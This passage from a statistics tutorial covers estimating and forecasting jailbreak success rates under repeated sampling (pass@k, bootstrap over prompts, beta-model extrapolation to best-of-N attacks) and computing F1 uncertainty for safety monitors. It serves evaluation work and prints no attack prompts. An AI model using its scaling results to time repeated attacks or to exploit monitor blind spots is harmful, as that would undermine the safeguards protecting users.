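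The formula assumes that the evaluator fixed $m$ in advance. If the evaluator instead stops testing a prompt at its first success, they can record whether that success came within $k$ attempts. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, so it does not apply to attacks that use information from earlier failures. For those attacks, the natural trial is one complete attack of up to $k$ attempts.

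### Resampling prompts, not attempts

As with a plain average, extra attempts on one prompt give no information about other prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* sampled 3.13 million answers per model, but from only 313 queries. As an estimate for new queries of the same kind, Llama's 74.0% is still based on 313 yes-or-no results, with a 95% normal interval of about 69% to 79%.

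Bowyer and colleagues write that they are unsure how best to construct a frequentist interval for pass@k. If the prompts are independent, the clustered standard error gives a simple one, because the score is an average of one estimate per prompt. Each prompt's $\hat q_i$ replaces its average score in the formula. The bootstrap equivalent resamples whole prompts and keeps each prompt's $\hat q_i$ unchanged. Both methods need many prompts, and both have the problems with rare events described in the previous section if very few prompts break.

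Redrawing the attempts within each prompt brings back the plug-in bias. If one of a prompt's ten attempts succeeded, a resample of ten contains no success with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, and the prompt then counts as unbroken. The opposite error cannot occur, because a prompt with no successes cannot gain one through resampling.

Redrawn attempts succeed independently with probability $c/m$, so the average of $\hat q$ over the resamples is exactly the plug-in estimate, $1-(1-c/m)^k$. For 200 prompts with $p=0.05$ and ten attempts each, the true score at $k=10$ is 40%, but this bias centres the scores from a hierarchical bootstrap (one that redraws prompts and then attempts) on about 28%. The 95% percentile interval would typically run from 22% to 35% and would contain the true score in only about 2% of experiments. For a plain average, redrawing attempts only makes the interval too wide.

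With 100 attempts per prompt and $k$ still 10, the downward bias shrinks from 12 points to about 1.4. Resampling whole prompts avoids this bias for any number of attempts $m\ge k$.

If the claim concerns only the prompts in the test, resampling whole prompts usually gives too wide an interval. The evaluator instead needs the variance of each $\hat q_i$, which involves $(1-p_i)^{2k}$, and estimating that term without bias takes at least $2k$ attempts per prompt. With $m=k$, a prompt on which the attack succeeded in the test could be one where it always succeeds within $k$ attempts or one where it succeeded by chance, and the evaluator may not be able to tell which from that prompt's data alone.

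### Beyond the attempts made

An evaluator may want the score at $k = 1{,}000$ attempts after making only $m = 100$ per prompt. No estimate based on the number of successes can then be unbiased for every $p$, because the expected value of any such estimate is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $m$, while $1-(1-p)^k$ has degree $k$.

A prompt that fails in all 100 attempts might have no chance of success or a one-in-1,000 chance per attempt. In the second case, all 100 attempts would fail 90% of the time, but at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed 63% of the time. Every bootstrap resample of the 100 attempts contains only failures, so resampling cannot distinguish the two cases. The evaluator has to assume a shape for the distribution of $p_i$, the per-attempt success probability, near zero and fit it to the prompts that succeeded once, twice or more.

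Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. At large $k$, the share of unbroken prompts is then roughly proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$. To forecast the score at $N$ attempts from $n$ attempts, they use

$$\hat S_N=1-(1-\hat S_n)\Big(\frac nN\Big)^{\hat\alpha}.$$

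If 80% of prompts break within 100 attempts and $\hat\alpha$ is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 92%. Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful prompts with 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. Forecasts of the score at 1,000 attempts, made from 100 attempts per prompt, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the plug-in estimate, which was never too high. The beta model's largest error was 6 points, when it forecast 82.5% and the actual score was 88.6%.

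Their confidence interval for this forecast accounts for error in $\hat\alpha$ but treats $\hat S_n$ as exact. But with 159 prompts, an observed success rate of 80% has a standard error of 3.2 points, which adds about 1.3 points to the standard error of the forecast. A bootstrap that resamples whole prompts, then refits $\alpha$ and recomputes $\hat S_n$ on each resample, would include both errors.

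A bootstrap interval would not include the error from choosing the wrong distribution. A beta distribution implies that every prompt breaks after enough attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports data that a single beta distribution could not fit, because some prompts broke on nearly every attempt and many others rarely or never did. Adding a group of prompts that never break to the model limits how high the score can go, but 100 failed attempts per prompt provide little evidence about the size of that group.

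Kazdan and colleagues also fit a beta distribution to the counts, and they criticise the common alternative of fitting a straight line to the scores at small $k$ on logarithmic axes. Those scores all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and their variances differ. A trend at small $k$ can also mask a slower one that dominates at larger $k$. In tests against 10,000 attempts per problem, the straight-line method sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. The beta fit was more accurate, partly because a sampling rule gave more attempts to the prompts with the fewest successes. However, Kazdan and colleagues note that even with unlimited attempts on a fixed set of prompts, the fitted score need not converge to the true one.

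Developers face a related problem when a deployed model will receive far more prompts than the test contained. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each test prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolates from the ten largest probabilities. The extrapolation relies on a result from extreme-value theory that, for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts with a probability above a high threshold $p$ is roughly linear in $-\log(-\log p)$.

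Jones and colleagues used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a log-normal model fitted to all the test prompts.

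A bootstrap cannot replace this extrapolation, because the highest probability in a resample can never exceed the highest in the test. The two are equal in about 63% of resamples. Jones and colleagues also warn that forecasts from ten prompts are sensitive to which prompts the test included, and that the method assumes deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

### Ratios and F1 scores

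Other safety scores are ratios of two totals that both vary from test to test, such as rule violations per attempted action. The normal interval then needs the delta method, which approximates a smooth function of averages by a straight line near the observed values. If $\hat\theta$ is a vector of averages over $n$ independent trials, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of a single trial, and $g$ is the function, then

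$$\mathrm{Var}\big(g(\hat\theta)\big)\approx\frac1n\,\nabla g(\theta)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,\nabla g(\theta).$$

The gradient $\nabla g$ contains the slope of the score with respect to each average. For a safety monitor, let $TP$ be the harmful outputs it catches, $FN$ those it misses, and $FP$ its false alarms. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, and Bowyer and colleagues derive its standard error:

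$$\mathrm{SE}(F_1)=\sqrt{\frac{F_1(1-F_1)(2-F_1)}{2TP+FP+FN}}.$$

A monitor with 18 catches, six misses and six false alarms has an F1 of 0.75 and a standard error of 0.070. The formula does not include the number of harmless outputs the monitor correctly ignored, so adding thousands more would not narrow the interval.

This formula assumes independent outputs. For clustered data, let $u_c=2TP_c$ and $v_c=2TP_c+FP_c+FN_c$ be the totals for prompt $c$. The delta method then gives

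$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{\sum_c(u_c-F_1v_c)^2}{\big(\sum_c v_c\big)^2}.$$

The standard error doubles to 0.140 if the 18 catches came from 18 different prompts, but all six misses came from a 19th prompt and all six false alarms from a 20th. A bootstrap that resamples whole prompts and recomputes F1 from the totals estimates the same uncertainty without a formula, but neither method is reliable when only two prompts account for all the errors.

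Bootstrap intervals can be unreliable for small samples even when outputs are independent. Bowyer and colleagues simulated F1 scores from 3, 10, 30 and 100 observations, drawing the true probabilities of the four possible outcomes from a uniform distribution. Bootstrap intervals consistently contained the true F1 score less often than their stated coverage, while Bayesian intervals stayed close to theirs. Bowyer and colleagues also consider the delta method unreliable for small samples.

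As in the clustered simulations, the Bayesian prior matched the distribution of the simulated probabilities. That prior has the same effect as adding one artificial case of each of the four outcomes to the data. Anglin's pseudo-count bootstrap adds the same four cases, and it performed well without a matching prior. In simulations with fixed precision and recall, its coverage was almost always close to 95%, while the ordinary percentile bootstrap's coverage was often below 95%, even with 100 to 300 texts.
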